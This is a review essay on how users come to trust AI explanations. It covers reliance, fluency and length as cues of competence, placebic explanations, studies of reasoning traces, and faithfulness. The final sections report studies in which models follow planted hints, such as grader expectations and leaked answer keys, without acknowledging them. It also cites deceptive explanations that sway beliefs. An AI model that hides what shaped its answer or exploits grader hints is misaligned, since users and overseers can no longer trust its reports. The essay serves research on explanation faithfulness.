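# Trust in AI explanations: how users judge competence, transparency and accountability, and what happens when explanations fail

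## Trust, reliance and explanation: the basic concepts

Explanation trust is trust in an AI system that rests on the explanations the system gives. The phrase is a working label, not an established term of art, and the research it covers grew up in separate fields. Engineering psychologists have studied since at least the 1970s how far operators trust autopilots, process controllers and other automation. Explainable AI, the branch of computer science that develops methods for showing why a model produced a given output, later took up trust as one of its main aims. A programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which ran from 2017 to 2021, set out to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as Atf and Lewis (2025) recount in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*

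Chatbots have since changed how users get explanations, because they give one in ordinary language whenever a user asks. By 2025 more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, according to figures cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Many users act on the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants who had talked with an AI system for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

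A woman has £5,000 in a savings account that pays 4 per cent, and a £5,000 loan at 7 per cent that falls due in a year. She asks a chatbot whether to repay the loan now, and it recommends doing so. When she asks why, it replies that the loan will cost her £350 over the year while the savings earn only £200, so repaying early leaves her £150 better off. She is convinced and repays the loan. The chatbot's explanation left out the lender's early-repayment fee, which may be nothing or £200.

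### Trust and reliance

The woman's trust is her willingness to depend on the chatbot when a mistake would harm her. Her reliance is what she does, in this case making the transfer. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in automation* that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI advice. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make risk to the user a precondition of trust, so the question of trust would not arise if she had asked only out of curiosity, with no loan to repay.

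Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system despite having a low opinion of it.

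A recent experiment found a large difference in trust but no clear difference in reliance. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human one. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against an effect of trust, because when advisers named a sum, it averaged about £36 for both AI and human advisers. That was close to what people gave without advice, so even a fully trusted adviser could have changed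 donations little.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so questionnaires are informative but far from a substitute for observing what users do.

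Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Annette Baier argues that people rely on a stool to hold their weight but trust one another, and that they feel betrayed only when trust is broken. Jacovi and colleagues follow this usage, and apply the word "trust" to AI because users attribute intentions to it. Experimenters who measure reliance on AI advice mean only whether people follow the advice.

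### The explanation and the process behind the answer

The chatbot's reply to "why?" is a second piece of generated text, which may or may not describe what led to the first. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. The interest calculation could be arithmetically correct and still have played no part in the recommendation, which might instead reflect how often the model's training text advises people to clear their debts.

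Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to do. She can check the arithmetic against her loan agreement regardless of how the model produced it. But if she wants to use the reply to predict how the chatbot will handle her mortgage next week, she needs to know how it actually arrives at its answers.

Users and experimenters meet several kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution: a score for each input, indicating how far it pushed a prediction one way or the other.
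- Reasoning trace: the intermediate text a language model generates before its answer.
- Summary of a trace: a shortened version of that text, shown to the user in its place.
- Post-hoc explanation: an explanation produced after the answer, to account for it.
- Dialogue: explanation over several turns, in which the user asks follow-up questions and the system responds.

These kinds of explanation overlap. The explanation the woman received, for example, was both post-hoc and part of a dialogue. Feature attribution is usually post-hoc as well. SHAP, a common method, varies the inputs to a finished model and records how the output changes. The result approximates the model's behaviour and can be incomplete or misleading, as Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) caution in *Unveiling the hidden layer*.

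Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, warn against treating reasoning traces as faithful explanations, even though traces look like the best candidates because they come before the answer. They cite evidence that traces do not faithfully represent a model's computations, and that the answer can be right even when the trace makes no sense to a reader. Most users never see the traces themselves, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what appear to be summaries.

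### Three judgements about the system

Users can judge a system's competence, transparency and accountability from its explanations. Competence-based trust is the belief that the system can do the task reliably. Perceived transparency is the user's sense that the basis of an output is clear, whether or not it is. Accountability is the judgement that someone or something answers for the output.

Matschak and colleagues, who measured versions of competence, transparency and accountability in a single experiment, describe them as "related but not interchangeable". For example, a rule such as "always repay the largest loan first" is transparent, but a user may rightly think it incompetent. Drivers follow a satnav even though they cannot describe how it calculates a route. If it sends them into a flooded road, they may hold it responsible while neither understanding it nor still thinking it competent.

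Accountability covers answerability and responsibility attribution, and a user may ascribe one to an AI system without the other. Answerability means that the user treats the system as able and obliged to give reasons for what it said, an expectation close to what the sociologist Harold Garfinkel called trust in conversation. Responsibility attribution is how far the user assigns the outcome of a decision to the AI rather than to herself or other people. A bank clerk has to explain a fee that somebody else set, so customers treat the clerk as answerable without blaming the clerk for the charge. Conversely, a driver may hold failed brakes responsible for a crash but does not ask them for reasons. The woman with the loan treated the chatbot as answerable when she asked why, but she may still blame only herself if the £200 fee turns up.

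Policy documents also use "accountability" to refer to the duties of organisations. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and colleagues tabulate, list auditing, reporting harm and redress under this term. A chatbot can keep explaining its answers even if no one has committed to refunding the user.

### Three models of trust

Much of the field builds on a model of trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and traces it to three perceived qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. To illustrate the differences, the paper describes a mentor who is expert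 and honest but has no attachment to a junior colleague, who might therefore hesitate to admit mistakes.

Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines, replacing ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Lee and See use the term calibration for how well trust matches what the machine can do. In one case of poor calibration, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

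Jacovi and colleagues distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust by what causes it. A user trusts a model to keep to some "contract", such as giving correct answers, and the trust is warranted only if the model's actual ability to do so causes it. If a user trusts a model because of its polished interface, making its predictions worse would not change her trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's actual trustworthiness, and measuring it again.

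Jones and colleagues ran something close to this test, measuring reliance. Participants discussed hard two-choice questions with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the trust these participants still placed in the assistant was unwarranted. However, the researchers had picked questions that people answer correctly only about half the time, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against.

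Of the three judgements, competence fits these models of trust best, because it corresponds to ability, to performance and to a contract of correctness. Jacovi and colleagues add that an AI model that is right half the time overall may be right far more often on one recognisable type of case, and a user who can identify those cases has good grounds to trust it there. An explanation that helps users identify them can therefore support trust without any change in average accuracy.

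Transparency fits these accounts of trust less well. Mayer and colleagues do not treat it as a separate factor, and include openness under integrity or benevolence. Lee and See's concept of process is closer, but it concerns whether a method suits the task, and a user can see a method clearly and still judge it unsuitable. Jacovi and colleagues describe intrinsic trust, which a user gains by understanding a model's true reasoning and finding that it agrees with her idea of sound reasoning. A user can perceive a model as transparent without meeting either condition, so an unfaithful explanation can create that perception.

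The three models fit accountability least well. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to cases where the truster perceives the other party "to act and react with volition", which is at best an uncertain description of a chatbot. In Lee and See's model, purpose reflects what the designers intended. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as indirect trust between people and leave it outside their model. None of the three has a separate component for answerability, the expectation that the system can give reasons on request.

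### Appropriate reliance

Whether reliance serves the user depends on the advice. Crossing right and wrong advice with the user's response gives four outcomes:

| | User follows the advice | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. The woman's transfer is appropriate reliance (top left cell) if the lender charges no fee and overreliance (bottom left cell) if the fee is £200, although her trust and the explanation are the same in both cases.

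*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition but notes that the literature has no settled one. Raees and Papangelis found three versions in 22 experimental studies. Ten studies used the simple scheme above. Another ten also recorded what participants would have decided alone, because agreement may be coincidence. If the woman had meant to repay the loan anyway, her transfer is little evidence of the chatbot's influence. These ten studies measured whether people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and whether people who started out right resisted bad advice. The remaining two measured whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful. All of these schemes require a correct answer, which many personal and moral questions lack.

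The table also makes clear why a rise in trust is no success by itself. Suppose a share *p* of a system's advice is right, and a user who cannot tell right from wrong follows a share *f* of it. The share of cases with appropriate reliance is then

*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*f*.

Suppose an explanation raises *f*, the share of advice a user follows, from 0.6 to 0.8 for right and wrong advice alike. Appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which the user follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, rises from 56 to 68 per cent if 80 per cent of the advice is right. It stays at 50 per cent if half is right and falls from 44 to 32 per cent if only 20 per cent is right. In all three cases the user follows 80 per cent of the wrong advice, up from 60 per cent, and is no better at recognising it.

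*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance can therefore rise because people follow advice more often, even if they get no better at judging whether it is right.

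The same caution applies to studies that measure only trust. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 of them, mainly on systems other than chatbots, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. A higher correlation would not necessarily have been better. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to produce trust, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. An explanation that empowers people in this way may well lower their trust. If the chatbot had added that it had no information on the lender's fees, the woman might have looked them up before she moved her money.

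Trust can also take the place of explanation. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models an explainer who searches through *N* connected concepts for one the listener already knows. If the two share *K* concepts, and every concept in the explainer's network links to every other, the search takes *N*/(*K* + 1) steps on average. With 100 concepts, that is 20 steps if they share 4, but only 4 steps if they share 24. Each step takes time, so even honest and capable parties may sensibly give up, and the listener then has to take the conclusion on trust. Truong and colleagues are particularly concerned that language models' easy but spurious explanations may win enough trust that people later ask for fewer explanations.

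## Competence: why a fluent explanation makes a system seem able

People often turn to an AI system because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge the one they get. The woman with the loan could check the chatbot's arithmetic, but not whether it was good at financial advice in general. She had to judge its competence by something else she could see, such as its explanation.

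### From explanation to ability

Users who cannot check an answer look for signs that usually accompany right answers. They take the presence of an explanation, its length, how smoothly it reads and how confident it sounds as evidence that the system can do the task.

With people this is a sensible habit, because someone who knows an answer can usually explain it better than someone who is guessing. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who are right can give a fluent explanation, and 30 per cent of people who are wrong can. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right before the listener hears the explanation, and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that come with a fluent one, the chance afterwards is

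*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the chance starts at 50 per cent, a fluent explanation from a person raises it to 75 per cent. But a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so *a* and *b* are both close to 1 and the formula gives back *p*. A listener who applies the human figures to the chatbot will put the chance at 75 per cent when she should have left it at 50.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, offer two hypotheses about why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. The first is that developers train models on people's choices between alternative responses, and people tend to choose longer, more detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has given an answer, it may go on to generate whatever text makes that answer most likely, and such text sounds assertive. The researchers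 compare this with the way people overrate an option after choosing it. Their experiments did not test either hypothesis.

An explanation may be even more persuasive when it is false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*).

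### Explanations with no content

Research from before chatbots suggested that an explanation can persuade people even when it gives them no information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library copying machine and asked to go first. When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed to a request with no reason, 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

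Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how "placebic" explanations, which give no real information, affect trust in software. Thirty participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app worked out calories and nutritional values, and ten saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

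Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The study can only suggest an effect, because it had ten people per group, all with a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. The placebic explanations also had a little content. The one for lunch included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and several participants mentioned that promise when they explained their choice. Real explanations still did somewhat better, with six people strongly agreeing that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group. Even so, the study is a good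 reason to include a placebic condition in such experiments. Without one, it is hard to tell what an explanation's content adds to the effect of simply being given a reason.

Some explanations make a system look worse. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human reader, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. This fits with the nutrition study if users judge a system by whether its explanations look reasonable. Readers have no reason to object to a remark that the algorithm needs someone's weight, but an explanation that, for example, identifies a dog by the grass behind it looks like a mistake even if the label is right.

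### Length

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell from a language model's explanations whether its answers are correct. Their 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also extracted the probability each model assigned to its own answer, but did not show participants this figure.

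A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 75 to 78 per cent of the time using the models' own probabilities, but only 59 to 60 per cent of the time using the participants' estimates. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The models therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to the reader. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

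In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was, with a median of 9 words. Short explanations added a reason and had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. Long ones had medians of 64 to 115. Participants' confidence rose at each step. The evidence was stronger for the step from no reason to a short explanation. Its Bayes factor was above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none. The factor for the step from short to long was 25.

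The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one the higher probability 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with no reason, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. Confident wording also raised their estimates, so designers can use less confident wording to warn users about doubtful answers.

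Participants had little else to judge the model by. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model was right in 39 per cent of those cases. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

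The models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so only 50 to 63 per cent of the answers were right. With a more accurate model, the same high estimates could be correct on average. Users would still need a way to spot its wrong answers, and longer explanations did not provide one.

### A test with hard exam questions

Palod and colleagues studied users who cannot check a model's answers. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, so they earned less if they accepted wrong answers.

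The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw a one-sided post-hoc explanation, generated by another model to support the answer. The fifth saw post-hoc arguments both for and against the answer.

The table gives the results as percentages. The false-trust rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted. The last column can be calculated from the first two.

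| Condition | Answers accepted | False-trust rate | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.3 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 54 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5 | 41.9 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 54 |
| Summary of trace | 58.5 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 64.6 | 51 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0 | 43.9 | 56.2 | 75.0 | 58 |
| For and against | 57.3 | 40.9 | 59.1 | 67.7 | 47 |

For example, people without an explanation accepted 57.3 per cent of the answers, and 47.3 per cent of those were wrong. Accepted wrong answers thus made up 0.573 × 0.473 = 27.1 per cent of all answers. Since half of all answers were wrong, participants accepted 0.271 / 0.5 = 54 per cent of the wrong ones. (Precision and the false-trust rate should add up to 100, and the published figures are out by up to a point.)

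According to the paper's abstract, traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The table supports this only in part. People who saw a trace or a one-sided explanation accepted more answers, but most of the additional answers were right. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by 4.

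The group without explanations had the highest false-trust rate, although the paper's introduction reports that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. The rate falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, as happened with the trace. Palod and colleagues attribute the high rate without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, but the other four groups came from the same population.

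The significance tests are inconclusive because they compare each group only with the one that saw arguments for and against. Two of the twelve comparisons of participants' judgements were significant. People without an explanation judged fewer answers correctly than the for-and-against group (*p* = 0.032), and people with a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers (*p* = 0.017). If there were no real differences, twelve tests would still produce 0.6 significant results on average. In the paper's simpler comparisons of the same proportions, the 95 per cent intervals for both differences include zero.

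No test compares the one-sided explanation or the trace with no explanation, although the claim that explanations create false trust depends on that comparison. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. A rough calculation that treats these judgements as independent puts the effect of the one-sided explanation on acceptance of wrong answers between a fall of 10 points and a rise of 18.

Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the rest came at random from a larger pool. Comparing groups on the four shared problems would have ruled out the possibility that some groups did worse because they got harder problems, but the paper gives results only for all eight together.

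Another measure in the experiment gives better evidence that participants relied on surface cues. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those who saw traces accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers whose trace they found helpful and 35.6 per cent of the others. The published figures imply that about 55 per cent of the answers with traces rated helpful were right, compared with about 44 per cent of the others. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, but acceptance differed by 51 percentage points between the two groups, while accuracy differed by only 11. Some of the difference in acceptance may arise because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and believing an answer may make its trace seem more helpful.

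Palod and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces persuade people because they resemble how a human expert works through a problem, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer.

### Arguments for and against

Showing readers arguments for and against an answer removes some of the cues they use to judge it. If both arguments are equally fluent, readers cannot accept the answer just because a fluent argument supports it, and they have to compare what the arguments say.

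In one example from the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument for its answer went through the solution. The argument against it mainly described possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong halfway through, without identifying any that R1 had made. A participant who noticed this had a reason to accept the answer, even without being able to do the integral.

People who saw both sides accepted 57.3 per cent of answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted 7 percentage points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call this the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. Yet people who saw the raw trace judged just as many answers correctly, about 60 per cent, against 53 or 54 per cent with no explanation. They accepted more wrong answers than people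 who saw both sides, but rejected fewer right ones.

Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the system is right. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong by design. If participants kept the same habits with a system that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would judge about 69 per cent of its answers correctly with the trace and 65 per cent with arguments for and against. Two-sided explanations make most sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

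Explanations that present both sides may also unsettle people who need no help. On problems that participants said they could solve immediately, those without an explanation judged 80 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who saw both sides. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, those without an explanation judged 47.4 per cent correctly, compared with 64 per cent for those who saw both sides. These subgroups are small, so the figures are suggestive at best.

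### Explaining a system's limits

An explanation can also include what a system does badly. Seymour and Such (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, asked 1,290 people in the UK who owned a voice assistant to read about an invented one. Every description covered how the assistant carried out a command, such as ordering coffee. Some added that it might start recording by accident, mishear a request and open the wrong app, or stop working without an internet connection. Others added information about privacy or security, or some combination of these. Participants then rated how much they would trust the assistant not to fail, on a seven-point scale.

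Adding information about possible failures to a description that already covered privacy increased doubts about the assistant's competence by 0.84 points. Compared with the bare description, however, information about failures did not significantly increase doubts unless the description also covered security. Replacing privacy information with security information raised doubts by 0.66 points, even though the description did not mention those failures. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that explanations about reliability make people more worried about reliability. Part of the effect seems to come from privacy information, which reassured people, and part from anything that sounded alarming.

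Participants' lower confidence may have been justified. Seymour and Such cite an analysis of Alexa's logs in which 26 per cent of requests came soon after another, a typical sign that the first had failed. But the assistant in their own study was fictional, so it had no failure rate to compare with participants' doubts.

A general warning also helps users less than an argument against a particular answer. A user who has been warned that her assistant sometimes mishears knows to expect mistakes, but not which of today's orders has gone wrong. She may then use the assistant less for everything, including what it does well.

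The descriptions had no detectable effect on whether participants trusted the manufacturer to respect their interests or to use their data only with consent. Those answers depended more on which brand of assistant participants already owned. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the explanations changed beliefs about ability without measurably changing beliefs about benevolence or integrity.

### Friendliness and evidence

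*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) varied how a voice assistant worded its explanations while keeping the facts and the synthetic voice the same. The participants were 140 older Americans, with an average age of 66. They saw illustrated scenes in which the assistant gave a reminder or an emergency alert to an older man living alone, and then explained why. They heard one of four personalities: agreeable, disagreeable, outgoing or reserved. When the rubbish had to go out, for example, the agreeable assistant "thought a reminder now might be helpful", while the disagreeable one told the man to take it out now.

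Participants who heard the agreeable assistant rated it more trustworthy, and said they were more willing to rely on it, than those who heard the disagreeable one. They did not rate it detectably higher on intelligence, the study's closest measure of competence. A further test ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, but not a smaller one. Over half of all responses to the intelligence questions were at the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to show.

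The evidence cited in an explanation affected how intelligent the assistant seemed. Each participant heard some explanations that cited earlier conversations with the man and others that cited live sensor readings from his home. Participants rated the assistant 0.17 points more intelligent on a five-point scale when it cited sensor readings. The advantage was 0.26 points in emergencies, and Mathur and colleagues found no difference for routine reminders. A current reading explains why an alarm has gone off better than something the man said last week.

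The effect of the evidence on trust depended on the assistant's personality. When the reserved assistant cited sensors instead of past conversations, trust in it rose by 0.31 points. The same change made almost no difference with the outgoing assistant (−0.03). Mathur and colleagues suggest this may be because terse wording presents the sensor data as direct evidence for the alert. The effect of the evidence on perceived intelligence did not detectably depend on personality.

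A friendly explanation can therefore increase trust without making the system seem more competent, and a questionnaire that measures only trust would miss the difference. It is less clear how much friendliness adds, because the experiment had no neutral personality for comparison. Participants described the disagreeable assistant as "rude" and "condescending", so its rudeness may have lowered trust more than friendliness raised it. Participants also only watched and rated the scenes, and never had to decide whether to act on an alert that might be false.

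## Transparency: feeling that one understands, and understanding

The woman with the loan asked the chatbot why, though she could have followed its advice without caring where it came from, as drivers do with a satnav. The reply made her feel she could see how the chatbot had reached its recommendation. This feeling, called perceived transparency, may have been mistaken.

### Disclosure, faithfulness and understanding

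People who call a system transparent may mean that it discloses something about how it reached an answer, that the disclosure is faithful to that process, or that its users understand it. A user can feel well informed even when any of these is missing.

Disclosure fails when the system leaves out something that affected the answer. Suppose the chatbot's reasoning trace included an observation that the woman sounded anxious about debt, but its reply mentioned only interest rates. The reply would still look complete because nothing in it would show that anything was left out.

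An explanation is unfaithful when the reasons the system gives did not produce its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. If the chatbot had replied that it compared only the two interest rates, it might have accurately described how it overlooked the early-repayment fee.

A user who can follow an explanation but cannot use it has not understood it. The woman might be able to repeat the interest calculation without knowing what the chatbot would recommend if the £5,000 were her only emergency savings.

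Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether they understand how an AI reached its answer. In the exam-question experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants felt that a one-sided explanation helped them understand this in 83.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the AI's actual reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards.

### How a language model accounts for itself

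A language model generates text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it. When the woman asks why, the model generates a likely continuation of the conversation so far, which includes its own recommendation. It has no record of its reasons that it could look up, so its reply may not report them.

An explanation that a model writes after making a recommendation may still be accurate, because as the model processes the earlier conversation, it can draw on internal activity that also shaped the recommendation. Its accuracy depends partly on how much of that activity the model can report.

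Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives some idea of how much a model's reports about its own thinking reflect what happens inside it. Researchers at the company, which develops the Claude models, identified internal patterns that each correspond to a word Claude might go on to use. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was active before Claude answered, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for rugby, Claude answered "rugby". Its report therefore depended on the internal state it described.

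However, these patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. In another experiment, the researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so its report did not match the information it used to write.

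An earlier Anthropic study tested whether Claude could detect changes researchers had made to its internal state. VentureBeat reported that Claude succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and often added details the researchers could not verify.

Asking a model for numbers instead of prose does not solve the problem. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. None of the three it examined used a principled method to estimate how much each part of a record influenced the decision. Separate post-hoc methods gave substantially more reliable explanations but took much more computing. The models' own explanations were sometimes less faithful when the decision was wrong, which is when a user most needs to know what happened. The study covered one narrow task, so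 the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually cannot tell what produced a model's answer, so they plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added hints to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and models followed the hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models that generate long reasoning traces. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

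*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, from undergraduate to graduate level, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. For the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

Young used two methods to check this. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint. In the second, any trace containing a phrase such as "professor believes" counted as an acknowledgement, and three other models judged the traces with no match.

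| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged according to phrase search and judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
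| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five hints | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models' rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better.

The two methods differ by 43 percentage points on the professor hint. A trace might mention the professor's view, reason for a while and arrive at the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a reader could easily conclude that the reasoning had determined the answer. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. A trace that omits an irrelevant hint is not unfaithful. The possibility of unrelated switches matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only 11 per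 cent of answers.

The wording of the hints seems to matter too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints it followed in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and perhaps the model had changed. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

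Users may learn even less from the final answer than from the trace. In a rougher keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. But the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to mention the hint.

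Ordinary users give hints without meaning to. The woman, for example, might have written, "I'm fairly sure I should repay it now, am I right?" *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models followed hints that encouraged them to please the user 45.5 per cent of the time, more than any other type, and acknowledged them 43.6 per cent of the time. Hints that cited an authority had the highest acknowledgement rate, 71.8 per cent, whereas Young's professor hint had one of the lowest, according to Claude Sonnet 4. So it is too early to say which kinds of influence models generally leave out.

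In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models correctly answered 1 to a number-sequence problem, then changed their answer to 0 when the prompt hinted at 0. In most of their traces, a reader would see reasons why 0 was right but no mention of the hint. A model trained with the paper's own method for making traces more faithful did mention it.

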